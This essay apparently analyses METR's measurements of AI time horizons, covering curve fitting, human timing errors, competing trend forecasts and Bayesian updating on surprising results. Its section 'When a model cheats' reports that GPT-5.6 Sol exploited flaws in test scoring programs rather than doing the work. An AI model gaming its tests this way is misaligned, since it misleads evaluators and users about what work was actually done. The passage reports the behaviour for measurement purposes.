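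The two curves differ most on long tasks. On a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon, the constant failure rate gives a success rate of 0.1%, while the logistic curve gives 12%. Ord judged by eye that the exponential curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic one, and called for a formal comparison. The exponential has one free parameter instead of two, which favors it if the fits are equally good. Human success rates don't seem to follow the exponential curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate predicts about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but their success rate there was still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as about 6%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes,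 or that the curve may mix people of different ability, which would also make it fall more slowly.

Repeated runs rule out the most literal version of the model, in which each run has an independent chance of failing in every minute. Under that version, six runs on a task at the 50% horizon would all have the same result only 3% of the time, but GPT-5's did on about two thirds of such tasks. The model can still hold across tasks if each extra minute adds a fixed chance that the task includes a step the AI can't do. In that case, running the AI again would rarely help.

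The required success rate affects the length of the horizon much more than how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, Ord's rule implies that the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about three and a half years after the 50% horizon.

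That last figure is an extrapolation that nobody can check with the current task suites. In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite has only 228. The estimate agrees with the 3/n rule of thumb, which gives 1% for 300 tasks. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the short tasks were impossible to pass, no model could exceed 98% on them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

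Even the 80% horizon is a less independent measurement than it seems. METR fits only two parameters per model, so results on long tasks help determine the whole curve. A model that improves on tasks it usually fails gets a flatter curve, which can lower its estimated 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at anything. Yet many users need high success rates, and METR says some tasks are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

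### When a model cheats

A scoring program can pass a run in which the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, so researchers have to decide how to count such runs. In June, METR (2026) reported three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how those runs were counted.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
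| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. That is about two and a half years of progress at METR's original pace of 207 days per doubling, and more than a year at the 89-day pace since 2024.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended. This can understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the scoring program, which is of little use to someone who needs the work done. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it is not neutral. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which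 is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR doesn't think the model is far above the current state of the art. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under the standard method and far above it if cheating counts as success. To measure a trend, researchers need to apply one rule to all models and report how often each one cheated. If newer models cheat more, the standard rule will show slower progress than a rule that accepts any pass.

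### Whose time counts

The time horizon also depends on the human completion time assigned to each task. For most long tasks, this time is an estimate. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how such an estimate can arise. HCAST is the collection that supplied most of METR's tasks. Nobody METR timed had completed the contributor's task, so its length came mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusted the tester but was uneasy about the incentive. This is one person's account of one task, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

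The measured times have attracted criticism as well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are too unreliable to support any conclusion about the pace of progress. The main objections concern the people METR timed:

- There were few of them. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and METR recruited mostly through its employees' professional networks.
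- METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work earned more. There were bonuses for success and for the fastest time on a task, but most participants could not expect to be the fastest.
- They often worked outside their specialty. On a set of issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster.

Witkin also objects to the tasks themselves. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, no other people or agents are involved, and the setting doesn't change while the model works. METR's researchers acknowledged these differences and scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resemble hard real-world work. None of the models they had tested by early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

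METR did not comment before the article appeared. In its January note, which responds to critics in general, METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed, and that different conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It says consistency mattered most because it wanted to estimate the long-run trend, not the exact horizon of any model. Adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the results.

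Some of METR's practices bias the times in the other direction, making hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR counts only successful attempts, which leaves out slow people who gave up, and according to the HCAST contributor, it also mostly cut people off after eight hours. The comparison with METR's maintainers measures how much it helps to know the code in advance, and a newly hired engineer wouldn't know it either. A company that wants to know whether AI can replace its own experts should use those experts' times, but METR's choice is reasonable for work the company would give to an outside contractor.

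### Can bad timings create a trend?

If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the horizon's doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform, because very short tasks leave little room for error, while experts might finish the long ones in much less than the recorded time. The measured growth would then be faster than the real growth.

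We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by assuming that the times for one-minute tasks are right and that the overstatement grows steadily with task length on a logarithmic scale.

| Overstatement of 8-hour tasks | Their true length | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 207 days |
| 2-fold | 4 hours | 233 days |
| 5-fold | 1.6 hours | 280 days |
| 18-fold | 27 minutes | 389 days |

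Even the most extreme case slows the trend by less than half, and the growth remains exponential. Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty because they treat the human times as exact, but that doesn't make the graph uninformative. In the comments at Transformer, which published the article, a reply that appears to be Witkin's says the graph should not change anyone's views at all. The calculation suggests that it should, at least for a reader who was unsure whether the horizon doubles every year or every ten years. The calculation doesn't show that the same pace holds for messier work, which depends on how fast models improve on messier tasks, not on how low their success rate was at the start.

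Recent changes in pace are more vulnerable to errors in task length. If a horizon grows from one hour to eight, it has doubled three times. But if the 8-hour tasks really take four hours, it has doubled only twice, and the true doubling time is 50% longer. Most long tasks have only estimated times, and METR acknowledges that a systematic error in those estimates could have distorted its picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

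### People fail long tasks too

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, objects to using a fixed success rate such as 50% for tasks of every length. The people METR timed often failed the longest tasks, and a curve fitted to their results puts their success rate at about 22% on 16-hour tasks. The essay therefore defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as likely to succeed as those people. Under that definition, GPT-5's horizon rises from 2.3 to 4.5 hours, and the trend's doubling time falls from 6.8 to 1.9 months.

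The new horizon is the point where two fitted curves cross, so it is very sensitive to their slopes. As the slopes become similar, the crossing point moves rapidly toward infinity. This soon happened with Claude Opus 4.5. A follow-up discussion was titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The measure's author warned against reading much into the number and called for better human data.

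METR itself gives little weight to the human success rates, because participants had weak incentives to persist with long tasks. People who could drop a difficult task and start another would have a low success rate. It is sensible to compare AI with people, but the participants need a reason to finish.

### The MIT survey's guesses

Most workers in the MIT survey estimated a task's length after reading the five answers, which could have influenced their estimates. An appendix to the July revision suggests this made little difference, since the slope of the success curve is 0.262 with estimates made before the evaluation and 0.270 with estimates made after it.

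Random errors in the estimates are a bigger concern, because they flatten the curve. If some tasks reported as ten hours long really take one hour, and some reported as one hour really take ten, the "short" and "long" groups become more alike. Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether this could explain why their curve is much flatter than METR's. They treated the workers' estimates as the true lengths, generated successes and failures with METR's slope of 1.08, then added random errors to the lengths. The slope fell to 0.27, the slope of their own curve, only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

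The simulation probably overstates how much error it would take. The workers' estimates already contain their errors, so the true lengths must vary less than the reported ones. For errors unrelated to the true length, the usual approximation is

measured slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true log-lengths / variance of reported log-lengths)

In the March data, the middle 80% of reported lengths ran from 25 minutes to 30 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the log10 scale. Errors would have to account for three quarters of the reported variance to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. The median error would then be about 2.5-fold, not 5.5-fold.

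Someone guessing how long an imaginary assignment would take could be off by that much. But then the middle 80% of tasks would really take between about one and eight hours, which is hard to believe when the survey's examples range from writing three restaurant checks to designing a nine-month leadership program. Timing errors could therefore explain a good part of the difference from METR, but probably not all of it.

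These errors would also affect the doubling time, which is proportional to the slope. With a median error of twofold, the true slope for frontier models would be about 0.52 instead of 0.308, and the July doubling time would be 4.5 months instead of 2.7. The estimated rise in the success rate would hardly change, as long as the errors are unrelated to the models' release dates.

The simulation also doesn't cover the possibility that workers judge long tasks less strictly than short ones. The restaurant checks have correct totals that workers can check to the cent. The leadership program would supposedly take a person a week, but the model delivers at most 700 words, and no one can test whether the plan would work. If workers demand less of answers to long tasks, the success curve will be too flat even if every time estimate is exact. To test this, researchers could time experienced workers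 on a sample of the assignments and have other workers rate the results alongside the models' answers.

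## Does the fitted curve carry the conclusion?

METR's chart of time horizons comes from two separate fits. The first is a success curve for each model, which gives that model's horizon. The second is a line through the horizons of successive models, which gives the doubling time. An error in one success curve moves one point on the chart, while a different choice of line changes the trend even if no point moves.

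### METR's success curves and the March correction

In each model's success curve, h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness. METR chooses the values that make the model's passes and failures most probable, and these also give the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracket equals one quarter. The steeper the curve, the closer the 80% horizon is to the 50% horizon.

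Until March 3, 2026, METR's software also subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when it compared candidate curves. Statisticians often use this technique, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here it was a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data determine the left side of its curve much better than the right. A flatter curve through the same results crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the horizons of strong models. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

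A 20% cut in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at 89 days per doubling. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so cutting only the last value by 20% would lengthen the long-run average doubling time by only about 5%.

### When better results shorten the horizon

Even the corrected logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on these tasks and the model achieves 90%, the fit flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable.

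METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit, including:

- one slope shared by all models
- a cap of 99.5% on the chance of success, so that a failure on an easy task is less surprising
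- curves with other shapes, such as the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly
- methods with no fixed formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of about 2. Most alternative methods gave a shorter 50% horizon, by up to 35%. The choice of method generally had less effect on other models, which are further from the limit of the suite.

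To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best, so giving each model its own slope evidently adds more noise than information.

A separate dataset also suggests that the exact formula matters little in the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay to a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of the same order of magnitude.

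The choice of tasks and the errors in their lengths matter at least as much for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic fit, all tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

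Dropping the public tasks lowers the horizon mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If they are, the 40% drop shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon.

For the correction, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to lengths without errors. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for frontier models. But the correction makes the different success curves agree better. Four of them, including the standard one, give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes on the full suite.

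The gap between the top and bottom rows is 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months at the 89-day pace.

### Is a tenfold longer task always harder by the same amount?

METR's logistic formula assumes that it is. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's data. They started from the version with a shared slope:

log-odds of success = α − β · log2(t)

Each model has its own ability α, and β is the same for all. The next fit replaced log2(t) with a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces. The spline could bend to follow the data but could never fall. All models share it, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, but that predicted less well, probably because one model has too few results to determine the curve's shape.

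Their other model comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. It estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A task's difficulty is the spline's value at the task's length, plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. Two tasks that each take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty.

To judge the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. If an AI model fails a task, a prediction of 90% scores 0.81 and a prediction of 60% scores 0.36. Other scores measured how well the 50% and 80% horizons separate successes from failures.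 Combining the scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave twelve comparisons. The shared-slope version beat METR's original one on eleven, and both new statistical models beat the shared-slope version on all twelve.

Much of the improvement comes from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the shared-slope version and both new versions give nearly the same curves.

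The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A model needs only a small gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and a much larger gain to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both steps are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart, so equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal progress.

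The straight-line assumption probably didn't produce the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability instead of time horizon, rescaled it to match METR's chart, and got almost the same points (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The estimate of ability uses a model's results on every task, so one flat stretch has little influence on it. They suggest that METR's chart may track ability on the whole suite more closely than it tracks time horizons as defined. The match isn't independent evidence for the trend, since both series summarize the same test results.

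Whether a trend looks exponential depends as much on the scale as on the progress itself. Ability rises in a roughly straight line, which becomes an exponential curve when converted into hours. Lewis makes this point in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons curve sharply upwards, but Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes.

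We also don't know how task length relates to difficulty beyond the longest tasks. The suite ends at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay nearly straight after that. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, the horizon could jump from one to the other with little gain in ability.

### Where the trend line starts

Even with the horizons fixed, the doubling time depends on which models the line includes. To show how much this matters, the table uses each of the three doubling times that METR gave for its enlarged suite in January to project the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Each projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes.

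| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The three dates span 17 months, even though all three lines use the same measurements for recent models. A line fitted over a long window is less sensitive to an error in any one horizon, but it includes models built with very different methods and can hide a change of pace. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the line since 2023 but gives no interval for the line since 2024.

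An analyst should choose the starting date for a reason other than how the chart looks. A new line that starts where the dots seem to turn upwards will almost always be steeper than the old one, even if the turn is only noise.

### Leaving out one model at a time

A simple way to test a trend is to refit the line with each model removed in turn. The next table shows the results using METR's January values for models that set a record when they came out. One column uses only the four models from 2025, and the other adds two versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

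| Model left out | Doubling time, 2025 models only | Doubling time, with both GPT-4 versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 137 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 112 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | – | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 158 days | 136 days |
| o3 | 111 days | 138 days |
| GPT-5 | 124 days | 140 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 days | 138 days |

Using only the 2025 models and leaving out one at a time gives doubling times from 95 to 158 days. The earliest and latest models of the year affect the estimate most.

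In the longer series, removing any one of the 2025 models changes the result by at most three days. The two GPT-4 versions matter much more because they are the only early points. METR's own line since 2023 uses more models, including some from 2024, and should be more stable than this small example. Removing models one at a time can't detect an error that affects all of them, such as overestimated lengths for the longest tasks.

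### Did the trend bend in 2024?

One online analysis fitted METR's logarithmic horizons with a single straight line and with two joined lines. The two joined lines scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes each additional parameter. The author then refitted the joined lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date for the bend was April 2024, and the middle half of the dates fell between late February and early May. But in one run in twenty, the bend fell at the very start of 2023, so its date is less certain than that range suggests.

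The date matters because people often attribute the bend to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. If the bend came in April, several ordinary models were already on the faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of a series, measured how well each predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated both steps. Because the test scores only predictions, a curve with many parameters gains no advantage from closely matching the data it was fitted to. Epoch applied the test to four measures: its own index, METR's horizons on a log scale, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

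On the first three measures, a single straight line since 2023 predicted worse than separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in training. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

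Epoch AI also checked whether its ranking of curves depended on single observations by leaving out one at a time. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the winner in at least 5% of cases. On each measure, several other accelerating curves did well enough that Epoch can't give a precise growth rate. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, which didn't exist yet.

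The evidence for faster progress since 2024 is fairly strong for programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The cause and exact start date of the speedup remain unclear, and the finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a slowdown fits METR's data just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per year starts to fall, was June 6, 2025. METR's researchers had also fitted a sigmoid, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

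A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. This one has its inflection point in June 2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes, so it must level off near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR estimated its horizon on the same task suite at 289 minutes. The wide interval for that estimate included 200 minutes, but the simple sigmoid failed as a forecast within months, when METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

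The sigmoid had looked convincing because Ge and colleagues fitted it using squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Errors on the early models hardly affect a fit in minutes. A sigmoid that levels off at 200 minutes and passes through the 2025 data gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds, although METR had measured over five minutes. That estimate is too low by a factor of fifty or more, but it adds only about five minutes of error.

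| Fit | Average squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27 |
| Base model and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base model and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The last two rows show that these errors are a poor way to compare curves. The model in the bottom row includes METR's exponential as a special case, so its error could not be larger if both were fitted by the same criterion. Its error is more than eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the results on individual tasks rather than to the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all the errors were measured on data already used to fit the curves.

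In the rows that split ability into two parts, Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflection points keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off. A trend that looks exponential could therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, and it would end if the breakthroughs stopped. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

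This version stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so most of the newer results came too early to test the predicted plateau. These results, however, suggest that both curves were too low. Extrapolating from the best model in the dataset with a doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about four and a half hours by spring 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was 16 hours.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they are right in general, since no past data can rule out a future plateau. But *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, states without qualification in its full title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The evidence doesn't support that claim, and even the abstract says the aim isn't to establish a rigorous forecast.

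The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that every exponential must flatten eventually, but rarely at the moment someone analyzes it. It recalls official forecasts of solar power that predicted a leveling-off year after year while installations kept growing. For a process that nobody understands, it recommends assuming that the trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far:

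chance that the trend ends within t years = t / (T + t)

Here T is the age of the trend. A trend that began in 2019 is seven years old, so the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But this rule also depends on the starting date. If a new trend began in 2024, T is about two years and the chance rises to 50%.

### Different trends, equally good fits

Moss reanalyzed the data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), using a Bayesian version of item-response theory. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it with the data. Moss estimated task difficulties, model abilities and the trend over time together, and tried four shapes for the trend. All four matched the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differ:

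| Trend in ability | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth of the horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
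| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The three trends that keep rising give average dates for a one-month horizon that are within a year of each other. The saturating trend fits the past data equally well but almost never reaches that horizon. Each interval in the table holds only if its trend is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which trend to use. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the trend is correct, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

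A METR researcher objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes wouldn't fit the early models. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the models and found much the same result, apart from a visible kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth trend fits well. The kink helps reconcile the reanalysis with Epoch AI's result. Moss's main dataset starts at about the time of the kink, and a straight line fits well from then on, while Epoch's data include more of the slower period before it.

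The reanalysis scores each curve by how well it predicts individual results that were left out of the fit, including results from the middle of the period. This is an easier test than predicting later models' results from earlier ones. Two curves can score equally well on it and still differ in how well they forecast.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss's title also says that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. The argument relies on tasks of the same length differing in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success (log-odds of 1.39) on a task of typical difficulty. If a third of tasks are easier by 3 in log-odds, a third are typical and a third are harder by 3, the model succeeds on about 99%, 80% and 17% of the three groups, or 65% on average. Its 80% horizon is therefore shorter for a randomly chosen task than for a typical one. At 50%, the easier and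 harder tasks cancel out, so the two horizons are the same.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss first assumed that METR calculates the horizon for typical tasks and concluded that METR greatly overstates what models can do at 80% success.

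METR's researchers replied that their curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so it already reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong, but maintained that METR's figure doesn't correspond exactly to either definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The difference is probably because Moss's analysis counts errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

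The distinction between typical and randomly chosen tasks is sound, and anyone who quotes an 80% horizon should say which they mean. The claimed tenfold error isn't established. But careful analysts using much the same data have estimated 80% horizons both far below and well above METR's, so these figures deserve less trust than the 50% horizons.

### The MIT projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues fit success, task length and release date in one equation, so their forecast depends on the logistic formula throughout. In the July revision, they project that by 2030 frontier models will succeed on most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time. Their arithmetic is sound, since the July coefficients give 89% to 96% at the start of that year for tasks between six minutes and five days, which make up nearly all of the survey.

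The forecast extends a trend observed over 15 months by more than four years, to success rates that the models haven't reached. For the same range of task lengths, the fitted rates rise from 44% in mid-Q2 2024 to 78% in mid-Q3 2025. Between those rates, an S-curve is almost straight. Mertens and colleagues show that a straight line fits the relationship between success and task length well, so the data contain little information about how the curve bends near 100%.

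They warn that other formulas could give materially different forecasts at the extremes, and they repeated the projection with one alternative, the complementary log-log curve. It follows from the assumption that fatal errors accumulate over the length of a task:

success rate = exp(−C · t^κ)

Here t is the task length, and C and κ are constants to estimate. The projections were similar, which Mertens and colleagues call reassuring.

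The reassurance is limited because the two formulas behave alike near 100%, where the failure rate in both shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each year. The next table adds three other curves. All five pass through the two July estimates for 3.5-hour tasks, which are 57% in the middle of Q2 2024 and 69% in the middle of Q3 2025.

| Curve | Start of 2025 | Start of 2030 | Year it reaches 99% |
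|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 63% | 93% | 2034 |
| Complementary log-log | 63% | 92% | 2036 |
| Normal distribution (probit) | 63% | 95% | 2032 |
| Cauchy | 64% | 87% | after 2100 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 80% | 64% | 79% | never |

At the start of 2025, between the two data points, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, so no realistic number of additional ratings from that period would be enough to distinguish them. By 2030 they differ by 16 points, and the projected date for 99% success ranges from 2032 to never.

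Success rates in this survey may have a ceiling below 100%. Some workers may reject almost any answer, and some assignments may be too vague for anyone to satisfy a manager without changes. If that applies to one rating in five, no model can exceed 80%, however capable. The survey has no ratings of answers written by people, which would show how often competent human work passes. Collecting such ratings would improve the 2030 forecast more than fitting more formulas to the same data.

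## How much should a surprising result change one's mind?

Skeptics of AI trends often reason from Twyman's law, named after the media and market researcher Tony Twyman, which says that a figure that looks unusual is usually wrong. Mistakes in data are common and can produce almost any number, while large real changes are rare. If a program's user count doubles overnight, a counting error is a better first guess than sudden popularity.

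Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis, shows when this reasoning works. If 5% of reports contain a serious error, then

chance of an error = (0.05 × E) / (0.05 × E + 0.95 × C)

where E is how often erroneous reports give the figure in question, and C is how often correct ones do. Suppose correct reports of the yearly gain in success rates are spread around 9 percentage points with a standard deviation of 6.4, and erroneous reports are spread around the same value with a standard deviation of 30.

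| Reported yearly gain | Chance that the report contains a serious error |
|---|---|
| 9 points | 1% |
| 15 points | 2% |
| 25 points | 18% |
| 30 points | 66% |
| 40 points | over 99% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern is general. Errors probably explain figures far outside the usual range, but not moderately surprising ones. A reader who cites Twyman's law to dismiss a 15-point gain is assuming either that errors are very common or that real gains hardly vary.

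### Why selected results are too large

A result can also overstate the true effect even when no one has made a mistake. Researchers and journalists pay more attention to large effects, and some effects look large partly because of noise. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures this bias with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect.

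Suppose the true gain is 9 points a year and a study measures it with a standard error of 5 points. Only estimates of at least 9.8 points are significant, so every significant estimate overstates the true gain. These estimates average 13.5 points, an exaggeration ratio of 1.5. If the standard error is 2 points, nearly every study finds a significant gain and the exaggeration disappears.

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Other research suggests that such differences are rarely much more than one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a study of this size would overstate its size eightfold on average, and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

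Gelman, who helped invent the method, wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use it himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance. Lakens found this surprising in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after a study. The warning about selection still holds, but a reader who wants a best estimate needs a different calculation.

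### Combining an expectation with a measurement

In a Bayesian analysis, what a person expected before seeing the result, and how unsure they were, is called the prior. If the prior and the measurement both follow bell curves, the updated estimate is

updated estimate = expected + w × (measured − expected)

w = (prior SD)² / ((prior SD)² + (standard error)²)

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose a reader expects a yearly gain of 9 points with a standard deviation of 4, and a study measures 15 points with a standard error of 5. The weight w is 16/(16 + 25), or 0.39, so the updated estimate is 9 + 0.39 × 6, or about 11 points. Its standard deviation is 3.1, which gives a 95% range of about 5 to 17 points. The reader should believe that progress is somewhat faster than expected, but not that it is as fast as the study measured.

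The next table shows how this result depends on the prior and on the precision of the study.

| Expected gain | Prior SD | After measuring 15, standard error 5 | After measuring 15, standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The readers in the last two rows start 12 points apart. They are 7 points apart after the smaller study and only 2 apart after the larger one, so good data can settle a disagreement between people with different priors. The exception is the reader in the second row, who was almost certain of 9 points and hardly changes their estimate. Someone who claims to be that certain should be able to give their reasons.

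The prior also has to come from separate evidence. A reader of the MIT study who took an expected gain from its pooled trend and then updated on its headline would count the same ratings twice. Gelman and Carlin's method has the same requirement, which they consider the hardest part.

Unsurprising results need the same checks. If the study had measured exactly 9 points, the estimate would have stayed at 9 but its standard deviation would have fallen from 4 to 3.1. A faulty study that confirms expectations therefore makes people more confident than they should be. METR's mistaken penalty on its success curves, for example, caused an error too small to notice at a glance on a chart where horizons double every few months.

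Checking only the surprising results also biases the overall record. Suppose five studies measure a true gain of 9 points, but coding mistakes add 5 points to one study's result and subtract 5 from another's. The errors cancel, so the average is still 9. Reviewers who expect slow progress will examine the study that found 14 points and accept the one that found 4. Once they correct the first, the average falls to 8.

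### Marcus on the 50% bar

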